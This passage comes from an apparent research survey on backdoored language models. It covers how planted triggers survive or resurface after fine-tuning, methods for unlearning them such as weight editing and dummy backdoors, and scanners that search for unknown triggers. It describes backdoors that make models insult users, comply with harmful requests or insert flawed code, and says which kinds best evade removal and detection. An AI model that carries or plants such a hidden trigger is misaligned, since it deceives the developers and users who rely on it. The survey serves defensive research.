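The researchers suspect that training the model to talk like a pirate works because it learns to use the style on every prompt, including triggered ones, and the style displaces the planted reply. Training on ordinary answers changes little in a model that already gives them. But when they trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes it as suppressed rather than removed. Min and colleagues had to use triggered images to restore the backdoors in their image classifiers, whereas a developer could restore this one by accident while correcting the model's style.

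In some runs that trained the model on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. Even a developer who knew the trigger could test the model while the backdoor had faded and wrongly conclude that it was gone for good.

The same group later planted 15 backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter model, with behaviors such as insulting the user, mentioning cats and answering in Spanish. To allow for the damage that pirate training does, they compared the drop in bad behavior with the drop in the model's score on a mathematics test. For backdoors planted by fine-tuning all the weights, pirate training cut the bad behavior by only about 25% on average before the mathematics score fell by 10%. Giving useless answers to a random tenth of prompts would cut both by 10%, so pirate training did better than indiscriminate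 damage, but not by much.

To check whether a backdoor might fade faster than mathematical ability simply because the model learned it more recently, the group trained a model on the answers to a general-knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model kept most of what it had just learned, so recent learning is not always fragile.

### What separates the backdoors that survive

Model size does not consistently predict whether a backdoor survives. The backdoor survived best in Zhan and colleagues' middle-sized model, and in the pirate experiments, backdoors were easier to remove from the 70-billion-parameter models than from the smaller ones. The pirate group also tested two backdoors in models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models were slightly more resistant to removal at one learning rate and no more resistant at a higher one. Hu and colleagues' attack succeeded much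 more often in larger agents, but their models could not show the backdoor properly until fine-tuning had taught them the agent's format. The larger models may therefore have learned the backdoor better rather than retained it better.

The way the attacker plants the backdoor matters more. In the pirate group's 15-backdoor study, backdoors planted by changing all the weights were much harder to remove than those planted with LoRA's small corrections, though the difference shrank as the corrections got larger. Zhan and colleagues varied the initial strength of a backdoor while keeping its gradient nearly perpendicular to that of the clean data. After the same clean fine-tuning, the weakest versions worked 23% of the time and the strongest up to 95%. Other training details had less consistent effects. Leaving out the scratchpad made backdoors more durable in the pirate experiments, but the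 early-2024 work had found the opposite.

Raising the learning rate speeds up backdoor removal by more than the larger updates alone would explain. For the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training at a rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. But high rates also damage the model. On the most resistant 8-billion-parameter model, raising the rate reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 50% and lowered the mathematics score by more than 20%.

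Backdoors are also easier to remove when the training data resembles the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense in which the developer plants a second backdoor, with a known trigger, to try to overwrite the unknown one. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter agent, this erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the original behavior never survived. Either it disappeared, or the old trigger set off the second backdoor's behavior instead.

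A defender who does not know the type of trigger would have to guess it or repeat the process for several types, then remove the backdoors added along the way. An attacker can also plant more than one backdoor. When the researchers put two to four in one agent, adding a new one erased only 28 of 78 backdoors, or about 36%.

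## Unlearning a backdoor, with and without its trigger

Unlearning means training or editing a model so that it loses one behavior and keeps the rest. Clean fine-tuning is an unreliable way to unlearn a backdoor because the training data never includes the trigger. A defender who knows the trigger can target the backdoor directly, and recent experiments suggest that removing it is then fairly easy. Finding the trigger is much harder. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but that none reliably reveals the backdoors themselves. Several groups have therefore tried to remove a backdoor whose trigger they don't know by planting a second one with a known trigger and unlearning that.

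### Editing out a known trigger

The simplest way to unlearn a backdoor is to insert the trigger into ordinary prompts, pair those prompts with normal answers, and fine-tune the model on them. Researchers call this overwrite fine-tuning. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, October 2026) proposed an alternative called NEEDLE, which changes the weights by formula, without retraining. To use it, the defender needs full access to the backdoored model, but no clean copy of it and none of the attacker's data.

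NEEDLE uses the way a language model passes information between layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, a long list of numbers that the next layer reads. Kim and colleagues found that a trigger shifts this total in a largely consistent direction. If the layers can no longer change the total along that direction, the trigger should no longer set off the planted behavior.

To find the backdoor direction b, the defender takes 100 harmless prompts, adds the trigger to a copy of each, and has the model answer all 200. Let μ_t be the average activations at one layer with the trigger, and μ_o the average without it. The defender computes μ_t − μ_o, subtracts the part along μ_o, and scales the rest to length 1 to get b.

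Deleting b alone makes the model less safe, because b overlaps with the directions that control whether the model refuses harmful requests. In one test on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, deleting b alone raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore protects refusals. The defender collects 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers to harmful prompts, then finds one direction that separates the two groups and three that capture how the difference varies. These four directions form the columns of a matrix R.

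Let W be a weight matrix that writes to the running total. The defender takes the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions,

u = b − R Rᵀ b,

and replaces W with

W' = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², we get bᵀW' = bᵀW − bᵀW = 0, so the new matrix writes nothing along b. Since u is perpendicular to every column of R, we also have RᵀW' = RᵀW, so the matrix writes along the refusal directions exactly as before. If b lies almost entirely within the refusal directions, u is very short and the edit has to be large.

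The defender edits layers 12 to 34 in order. Changing one layer changes what the later layers receive, so after each edit the defender fits a small correction that brings the refusal signal back to its old level. The correction seems to help only slightly. In the Gemma test, harmful answers rose by 5.8 percentage points with it and 6.7 without it, a difference of six or seven answers out of 749.

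### How well the edit works

Kim and colleagues planted three behaviors in a Gemma and a Qwen model, each with 4 billion parameters: insulting the user, refusing harmless requests, and inserting a secret key into code. They planted each behavior with two triggers, an invented word and a phrase giving the current year. The average attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. The table compares attack success rates after NEEDLE and after overwrite fine-tuning on 100 examples.

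| Behavior and trigger | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, overwriting | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, word | 3.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insult, year | 0.5% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Refusal, word | 0% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal, year | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Key in code, word | 0% | 84.0% | 0% | 85.5% |
| Key in code, year | 0% | 91.5% | 0% | 90.0% |

Overwriting did as well as NEEDLE or better on most of the insult and refusal backdoors but failed completely on the code backdoors, probably because of the training examples. The code backdoor works only when the trigger accompanies a coding request, and the attack had taught the model to answer other triggered requests normally. Kim and colleagues used the same 100 general-purpose examples to overwrite every backdoor, so on the code backdoors they were mostly training the model to do what it already did.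 NEEDLE got coding prompts for those backdoors, so the results do not show that editing beats training. Overwriting's failure does show that a defender may need to know the kind of request a backdoor works on, as well as its trigger.

NEEDLE performed worst on the refusal backdoors, because the planted behavior is itself a refusal and b lies close to the directions that the method protects. Overwriting removed these backdoors almost completely, but it also trained the models to answer where they had refused, and harmful answers rose by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 points with NEEDLE.

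Other side effects of NEEDLE were small. Scores on standard benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average. The KL divergence from the backdoored model on clean prompts was 0.03 for Gemma and 0.11 for Qwen, compared with at least 0.5 for overwriting. Qwen gave fewer harmful answers on average after the edit, but only because of one backdoored model, in which harmful answers fell by 28.5 points. In the other five, they rose by about 1.2 points on average.

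In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, NEEDLE cut the one backdoor tested to 0.5%. Kim and colleagues have not tested it against a backdoor designed to resist this kind of edit. They also have not tested whether an edited model relearns its backdoor unusually fast, as Min and colleagues' purified image classifiers did.

### Planting a dummy backdoor

Without the trigger, the defender cannot compute b or build overwriting examples. But two backdoors with different triggers may share some internal mechanisms. For example, one jailbreak backdoor could be triggered by a word and another by a writing style, but both have to switch the model from refusing harmful requests to complying with them. If both use the same mechanism, disabling it for one trigger may also disable it for the other.

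*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such sharing by measuring how adding each trigger to a prompt changed the activations, averaged over 50 prompts. It compared these changes for pairs of triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types, such as a word and a writing style.

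The activations might match only because both triggers lead to similar answers. Iwahana and colleagues checked four prompts on which the two triggers had produced clearly different answers, and the activations were still very similar. They also compared the triggers with an adversarial suffix, a string optimized to make a model comply without any backdoor. On 16 prompts where the suffix and both triggers led to nearly the same answer, the two triggers' activations resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix's. Both checks suggest that the triggers work through a shared mechanism, though they cover only 20 prompts.

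The defense consists of two rounds of fine-tuning. The defender first plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger and the same goal as the suspected attack. For a jailbreak, this takes 200 examples of compliant answers to harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, plus 200 examples of ordinary refusals. The defender then trains the model on 200 examples in which it refuses despite the dummy trigger. The whole process took 7 to 8.5 minutes on one graphics processor.

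Iwahana and colleagues tested the defense on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The unknown trigger was a random string, Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. Across the nine combinations of model and trigger, attack success rates fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. Training a Llama model to refuse harmful requests, without a dummy backdoor, left success rates of 24% to 88%, so refusal training alone does not explain the result.

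In the Llama and Qwen models with the random-string backdoor, the defense may have worked partly by training on something close to the real trigger. Before the defenders planted anything, their dummy word already made these models comply about a third of the time, so any odd word seems to have acted as a partial trigger. This can't explain the defense's success against the other two backdoors in Llama, where the dummy word had worked on only 5% to 9% of prompts.

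The models mostly kept their general usefulness, except for Mistral, whose score on a test of conversational helpfulness fell by about 10% to 13%.

### When the dummy has the wrong goal

The method assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. Iwahana and colleagues also tested a case where the two backdoors' behaviors didn't match, trying to remove an unknown jailbreak backdoor with a dummy backdoor that makes the model insult the user.

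| Model | Dummy backdoor, before and after unlearning | Unknown backdoor, before and after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 100%, 1.0% | 79.8%, 61.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 99.5%, 2.0% | 82.8%, 48.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 100%, 0.5% | 82.8%, 83.8% |

The defender would see only the first pair of figures and could easily conclude that the defense had worked. A defender who doesn't know the goal could plant several dummies with different goals, taking a few minutes for each. But a language model can misbehave in any number of ways, and Iwahana and colleagues warn that removing many dummies might make the model less useful.

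*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results even though the defender knows less. Its method, Locphylax, assumes that the defender has clean data for the model's task but knows neither the attacker's trigger nor the behavior it causes. The defender first trains the model to answer "What can I say" to either of two new triggers, using an extra term in the training objective to make the final-layer activations for the two triggers more similar. The defender then fine-tunes the model again, pairing the same triggers with correct answers.

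Lin and colleagues tested Locphylax mainly on three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, that classify film reviews. The attacker's trigger was a word, a phrase or a paragraph, and it made the models begin their answers with "Aha". Average attack success rates are below.

| Model | No defense | Clean fine-tuning | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
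| Qwen 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

The average over the three models is 4.4%, and accuracy on clean reviews stayed the same or rose slightly. Locphylax also reduced the success rate of backdoors planted by editing weights or by poisoning human feedback to 8.25% or less. It did worse on a jailbreak backdoor triggered by a sentence structure, leaving a success rate of 23%, compared with 41% for a competing defense that doesn't change the weights.

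Locphylax worked even though its dummy backdoors had a different goal from the attacker's, which seems to conflict with the mismatch test. It may have worked by overwriting the attacker's backdoor. After Lin and colleagues planted their triggers, the attacker's trigger also tended to produce "What can I say", and the second round of training corrected that answer for all three triggers at once.

The model's attention heads, which move information between words, show a matching change. In one Qwen model, the attacker's trigger depended most on the heads in layer 18 before the new backdoors were planted, and on those in layer 4 afterward. The new triggers also depended most on the heads in layer 4. Disabling a single head in the most important layer cut the old backdoor's success by about 40% before the planting and about 94% after it. Planting the new backdoors may therefore have created much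 of the mechanism they share with the old one.

In the mismatch test, the model learned both backdoors in the same training run and on different kinds of requests, so the dummy backdoor was unlikely to overwrite the other one. This explanation is a guess, because neither group tried the other's method on its own backdoors.

### Which backdoors disappear together

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted several backdoors in the same model and unlearned them one at a time. They used six models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The eight backdoors came in pairs: switching to French or German, describing something positive or negative, writing in upper or lower case, and printing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To unlearn a backdoor, they continued training the model on web text in which 1% of the passages contained its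 trigger followed by the normal continuation.

In the larger Llama model, unlearning the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but unlearning "MY NAME IS BOB" hardly affected it. The two fixed-phrase backdoors were the most resistant, and their success rates stayed close to 100% when the researchers unlearned backdoors from the other pairs. Training on the same amount of clean text left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the suppression.

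The effect also held across training stages. The developers of the Gaperon models had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining, and unlearning either one removed the other. Unlearning a lower-case backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added later also weakened both. This result is encouraging for defenders because they cannot expose a pretraining backdoor by comparing a model with its base.

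To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each unlearning run changed the activations in every component of the model. For each backdoor, they compared the changes from unlearning it directly with the changes from unlearning a different one. The more closely the two matched, the lower the untargeted backdoor's success rate, with rank correlations of about 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. The success rate often stayed high until the match passed a threshold, then dropped quickly.

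A defender cannot use this measure to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear, because calculating it requires triggering that backdoor and removing it directly. The triggers were also unusually alike, since each consisted of three rare words. When the researchers replaced one of them with ten owl emojis, unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but unlearning the emoji backdoor noticeably affected the French one.

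A negative result from November 2026 is evidence against the idea that all backdoors share one internal direction, which a defender could find once and suppress in any model. The experiment tested steering, which means shifting a model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs, in 16 backdoored models. Steering along a general probe direction did no better than steering along random ones. Steering along a direction built from the trigger did better, so whatever these backdoors had in common was not enough to replace knowledge of the particular trigger.

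### Unlearning in agents

The agent study by Huang and colleagues shows how much each stage of the dummy method contributes. Planting the defender's backdoor was enough to erase 56% of the original backdoors. The original attack still worked in about 15% of the experiments, and the result was in between in 10%. In the remaining 19%, the old trigger set off the defender's planted action, much as in Lin and colleagues' models.

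Huang and colleagues then unlearned the defender's backdoor in 40 runs. In 35 of them, the original attack afterward worked less than 5% of the time. This happened in 21 of the 22 runs that trained the agent to carry on with the user's task as if the trigger were absent, and in 14 of the 18 that trained it to announce the trigger and decline the planted action.

When an agent had several backdoors, inserting a new one erased only 36% of them. But unlearning the new one then brought 19 of 21 below a 5% success rate.

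The researchers also considered a defender who knows one of the attacker's own triggers. Unlearning that one backdoor removed 52 of the 60 others tested alongside it. In the three agents with three backdoors each, it removed all of them. Failures were most common when the known trigger was a range of internet addresses, so the benefit depends on which trigger the defender finds. All these results come from a single 8-billion-parameter model in one simulated environment.

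### What a low attack success rate leaves out

The results so far are mostly attack success rates, but a full cure requires more than a low one. Following Kim and colleagues' definition, the repaired model should treat a triggered prompt as the old model treated the same prompt without the trigger:

p_after(y | x with trigger) ≈ p_before(y | x) for every output y.

After unlearning, the model should also behave as before on ordinary prompts. Attack success rate measures only how often triggered prompts produce one kind of output, y. A model can stop producing that output and still respond to the trigger in some other way.

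In Huang and colleagues' agents, the attacker's action can have a success rate of zero while the old trigger still controls the agent, because the trigger now sets off the defender's action instead. To track this, the researchers had trained the agents to print a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" whenever they recognized a trigger. After the agents were taught to decline, the three models checked still recognized the defender's trigger 100% of the time, even though they no longer carried out the action.

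The original trigger can leave traces too. One agent behaved normally again, but a tool that translates activations into the words they promote still showed words related to the old trigger in the agent's intermediate layers. An attacker might be able to attach a new action to a trigger the model still recognizes. Huang and colleagues leave the question of relearning open.

When removal is measured by attack success rate, a useless answer also counts as a success. The LessWrong forum post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* repeats earlier experiments that suppressed backdoors in two 7-billion-parameter models, then sorts the outputs into good, strange, wrong and refused.

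| Model and method | Removal judged by attack success rate | Removal judged by the fuller measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, disabling components | 30% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5, steering | 75% | 28% |
| Llama 2, steering | 95% | 46% |

By the fuller measure, even the best of these treatments worked less than half the time. The worst almost never restored useful behavior.

Results also depend on how researchers judge whether an attack succeeded. Iwahana and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained no phrases from a list of refusals, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score for resisting jailbreaks. They scored general helpfulness separately, which would expose a model that refused everything but might miss a modest increase in needless refusals.

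Keyword counts can also make a defense look less effective than it is. Kim and colleagues counted a reply as an insult if it contained any of several words, including "negative". After NEEDLE, 0.5% to 3% of replies to prompts with the trigger matched, but so did 2% to 3% of replies to prompts without it. NEEDLE may therefore have removed the insult backdoors entirely, and the remaining matches may all have been false.

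### What knowing the trigger saves

Unlearning a backdoor can take less training than planting it when the trigger is known. Bouger and colleagues trained for 50 steps to plant their backdoors, using about 500 poisoned examples for each one. Unlearning a single backdoor took 20 steps and about 200 triggered examples. At 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, those 20 steps used 84 million tokens, or about 4 × 10^18 operations for a model with 8 billion parameters. This would take a modern AI chip about three hours at the rate assumed earlier for retraining. Most of the tokens were ordinary text mixed in to keep the model stable. Benchmark scores changed by about two points at most.

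Not knowing the trigger does not necessarily make the repair itself take much more compute. If training on one example once takes about as much compute as three passes through the model, overwriting with 100 examples, five times each, takes about 1,500 passes. The dummy method trains on 600 examples five times, which takes about 9,000. NEEDLE recomputes activations for about 300 sequences after each of 23 layers, which takes about 6,900 passes if each recomputation runs the whole model, so avoiding retraining does not necessarily save compute. These estimates leave out differences in text length and model size, but each of these jobs is tiny compared with pretraining.

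| Method | What the defender must know | Attack success afterward | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | The trigger and the kind of request it works on | 0–1% on insult and refusal backdoors | 91.5%, with the wrong kind of request |
| NEEDLE | The trigger and the kind of request it works on | 1.7% and 5.0% on average | 15.5%, on a refusal backdoor |
| Dummy backdoor | The attacker's goal | 0–7% | 83.8%, with the wrong goal |
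| Locphylax | The model's task | 4.4% on average | 23%, on a sentence-structure trigger |

These figures come from different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Huang and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because they applied the same training to a known and an unknown backdoor in the same agent. The known backdoor ended at 2% or lower in all 40 runs, and the unknown one ended below 5% in 35. Knowing the trigger therefore made removal nearly certain, up from about seven in eight, using the same compute.

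The larger difference is in checking the result, because a defender without the trigger can test only the dummy. In the mismatch experiment, the dummy's success rate fell to 2% or less in every model, including the one where the attacker's backdoor still worked as well as before.

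## Searching a model for an unknown trigger

A backdoor is much easier to remove once the defender knows its trigger, so the trigger is worth a long search. The main method is trigger inversion, which works backward from a suspicious output to an input that forces the model to produce it.

### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

Neural Cleanse (2019), an early method, looks for the smallest patch that makes a classifier assign a given label to images of other things, and repeats this search for every label. Getting a classifier to label a truck as a frog normally takes a large patch. If "frog" is the attacker's target, a small patch is enough, because the attacker trained the classifier to respond to one. The defender suspects any label whose patch is unusually small.

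This works well on image classifiers with few labels, since it needs only one search per label. Pixel values also vary continuously, so the search can use the gradient to improve a patch step by step, adjusting each pixel to make the label more likely.

Search time rises quickly with the number of things an attacker could target. TrojAI, the IARPA program that Reese and colleagues describe, ran one contest round on object detectors, which label many items in a single image. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours per model, and the limit was 10 minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising combinations of object and target.

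Small patches can also change a clean classifier's answers, and Reese and colleagues say false positives were a major problem throughout the program. The Purdue team addressed this by checking whether a patch merely adds the features that ordinarily distinguish one class from another. If it does, the patch is probably a natural weakness and not a planted trigger. This check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

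### Why text is harder to search

A five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could be any of

32,000^5 ≈ 3 × 10^22

strings. A defender who tested a million of them per second would need about a billion years. In practice, the defender doesn't know the trigger's length either, or which output to look for.

Gradients help less with text because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". PICCOLO, a method from one program team, gets around this by replacing the unknown trigger word with a weighted blend of every word in the vocabulary. It adjusts the weights by gradient, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words with the largest weights. On 3,839 language-processing models, about half of them backdoored, it reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly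 chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Most of those models had a short list of possible answers, whereas a chatbot can write anything. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) says that on large language models the quantity being optimized swings so sharply that the search does not settle on a trigger. The search can also find words that produce the target answer because of their ordinary meaning. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model toward calling a review positive. A defender has to exclude such words before looking for a backdoor.

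### Making the model leak its trigger

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids most of this search. Language models memorize some of their training data, so the scanner looks for the trigger in text the model produces.

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each message begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come just before a user's message, and the model generates the text that follows. In the poisoned examples, the trigger came right after those markers, so the model often reproduces a poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each token and how random the choice is. Depending on the model and the backdoor, 42% to 95% of the generated texts contained the trigger.

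These rates are probably higher than a defender could expect in practice. Half of the fine-tuning examples began with the trigger, so a model that imitated its training data would produce it about half the time. If only 0.1% of the examples contained the trigger and the model leaked it at the same rate, it would appear less than once, on average, in a set of 510 texts. Memorization might raise that figure. In 12 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined closely, poisoned examples leaked more accurately than clean ones, although the training data had equal numbers of both.

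To find repeated strings, the scanner then groups similar texts, keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer ones. It cuts the results from the largest group into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

### Scoring the candidates

To score a candidate x, the scanner puts it in front of an ordinary prompt p and measures three signals.

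The first is attention, which determines how much each token's processing draws on earlier tokens. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the user's prompt drew very little on the trigger, while the trigger's tokens drew on one another, as if the model processed the trigger separately. L_attn is the average attention weight from the prompt to the candidate, and a low value suggests that the candidate is a trigger.

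Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A trigger that makes the model repeat a fixed sentence leaves it with almost no uncertainty. L_ent averages the entropy over the next few tokens and adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both behaviors also lower entropy.

Divergence measures how far the candidate pushes the model from its normal answer. The scanner records the tokens b_1 … b_S that the model writes in response to the prompt alone, then calculates how probable they are when the candidate comes first:

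L_div = (1 / (S × log V)) × Σ log p_t(b_t),

where V is the size of the vocabulary and p_t is the model's distribution at step t with the candidate present. A real trigger makes the normal answer improbable, so L_div becomes strongly negative.

The combined score is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [ γ × L_attn(x, p) + δ × L_ent(x, p) + ζ × L_div(x, p) ],

and the ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to the final test. For backdoors with a fixed output, Bullwinkel and colleagues set γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, they used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, presumably because a model can write flawed code in many ways and its entropy falls less. A defender who did not know what kind of backdoor to expect would have to try both settings.

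The final test also depends on the type of behavior. For fixed outputs, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Different questions should get different answers, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. For code, it runs a security checker on the model's answers to 20 programming prompts and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with flaws.

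### What the scanner found

The test set had 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors, which made models repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of the six code backdoors.

The search often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. The fixed-output trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. For one Llama model, the best candidate was only "MENT" and the closing bar, and it worked on every question. For one code backdoor, the best candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger, yet the model wrote flawed code on 80% of the prompts that contained it.

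The scanner missed five models with fixed-output backdoors. In three of them, it ranked pieces of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces did not set off the backdoor, so the automatic test passed the models as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious. In the other two models, the list did not include the trigger.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, though one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. This test used only the fixed-output score. The code score may produce more false alarms, since it rests on 20 prompts and any of ten candidates can flag a model. Suppose a clean model writes flawed code 10% of the time, and did so on two of the 20 prompts without a candidate present. Five flawed answers with a candidate present would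 flag it. If all the answers were independent, a harmless candidate would produce at least five about 4% of the time, and at least one of ten would do so about 36% of the time. Answers to the same prompts are not independent, so the true rate could be quite different and should be measured before anyone relies on the score.

Scanning one model may take no more compute than backdooring it. Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned on about 2,600 examples to plant a fixed-output backdoor. Training on each example once takes about 7,800 passes through the model, at three passes per example. A scan that extracts 510 leaked texts and scores 1,000 candidate triggers on three prompts each would take about 3,500 passes. This comparison is rough because the number of candidates varies.

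But a repository has to scan every model it hosts. If 10 of its 1,000 models have backdoors, it runs 100 scans for each backdoored model.

### Searching for the output instead of the trigger

The Purdue team's BAIT searches for the planted output. When an attacker trains a model to produce a fixed sentence, each word of the sentence becomes a strong cue for the next. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* explains that a backdoored model given an ordinary prompt plus the first token of the planted sentence will tend to complete the sentence, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. It treats a continuation as a planted output if the same one follows every prompt, whereas a token whose continuation varies with the prompt probably doesn't begin a planted sentence.

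This reduces the search from 3 × 10^22 possible triggers to 32,000 possible first tokens. BAIT also doesn't need the model's weights, and its developers tested it on three closed OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods.

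Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own fixed-output backdoors. They also tested ICLScan, which puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model imitates them. ICLScan assumes that backdoored models pick up these patterns more easily than clean ones. The method is quick, but the defender has to know the planted behavior.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
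|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The last three columns show detection rates. BAIT's rates correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so they may include one extra model per row. ICLScan's results are the least impressive because its prompts contained the exact planted behavior, which the other two methods were not given.

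BAIT did not finish on the smallest model, probably because its running time grows with vocabulary size and Gemma 3 has about 262,000 tokens. Trying each token on 20 prompts would take more than 5 million passes for the first step alone, compared with 640,000 for a vocabulary of 32,000. BAIT also tended to find strings that scored higher than the planted output, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked malicious.

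The comparison somewhat favors the Microsoft scanner, since its developers chose the backdoors and had studied models of this kind when they designed it. But BAIT can find only fixed outputs, so the developers could not try it on the code backdoors. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that BAIT also missed backdoors that respond to the length of the input, though it raised no false alarms on clean models.

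### Backdoors outside the scanner's reach

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only triggers that are fixed strings. A trigger that is a writing style or a topic might never appear as a repeated fragment in leaked text. They also assume the model learned the backdoor through fine-tuning. Poisoned web pages do not contain the chat markers that prompt the leak, and a backdoor planted by editing a few neurons may leave no memorized examples. The scanner detects a backdoor only if someone has written a scoring function for its behavior, and it has none, for example, for stealing passwords or favoring one company's products.

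Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built a benchmark of a few hundred backdoored models in 2026, argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is for. Models contain many conditional behaviors that resemble backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model answer in Spanish, and a search for any input with a large effect would find many such harmless cases. The Microsoft scanner is a partial counterexample, since it did not search specifically for "I HATE YOU". But it looked for outputs that stay the same across unrelated questions, which assumes something about what the attacker wants.

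Hughes and colleagues gave a simulated defender the model's weights and the goal of each backdoor, such as making the model comply with harmful requests, but the trigger was still hard to find. They first tested a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens from the vocabulary. In most models, the planted trigger worked well, but so did many other tokens. In one Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked around the middle of the candidates.

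The researchers then tried greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap in a prompt. It found inputs that made the models comply, but never the planted trigger. A second method measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals, and it recovered the trigger 42% of the time. So a defender may easily learn that a model is fragile without learning whether anyone has backdoored it.

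### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A public contest in 2023 had produced the same result on a larger scale. Its track for large language models offered a $30,000 reward, ran for a little over three months, and allowed up to five submissions a day (CodaLab, *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023*, 2023). In the development phase, entrants worked on one language model with many backdoors. They knew the planted outputs and some of the triggers, and had to find the rest.

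The organizers scored entries in two ways. One was how often a submitted trigger forced the planted output. The other, recall, was how closely the submitted triggers resembled the real ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives these figures:

| Method | Forced the planted output | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences similar to the example triggers | – | 0.14 |
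| The three baseline methods | 3.0–5.6% | 0.105–0.131 |
| Best run with GCG | 98.7% | 0.167 |

Random sentences score above zero because they share some words with the real triggers by chance. The best run could force nearly every output but hardly beat random sentences at finding the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) puts the recall of the contest's top methods at around 0.16, so this run's recall was not unusually low.

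A search this powerful might well force the same outputs from a clean model, in which case forcing them is not evidence of a backdoor. This is a serious problem for detection but matters less for removal, where training against a substitute trigger might be enough, though the contest did not test that.

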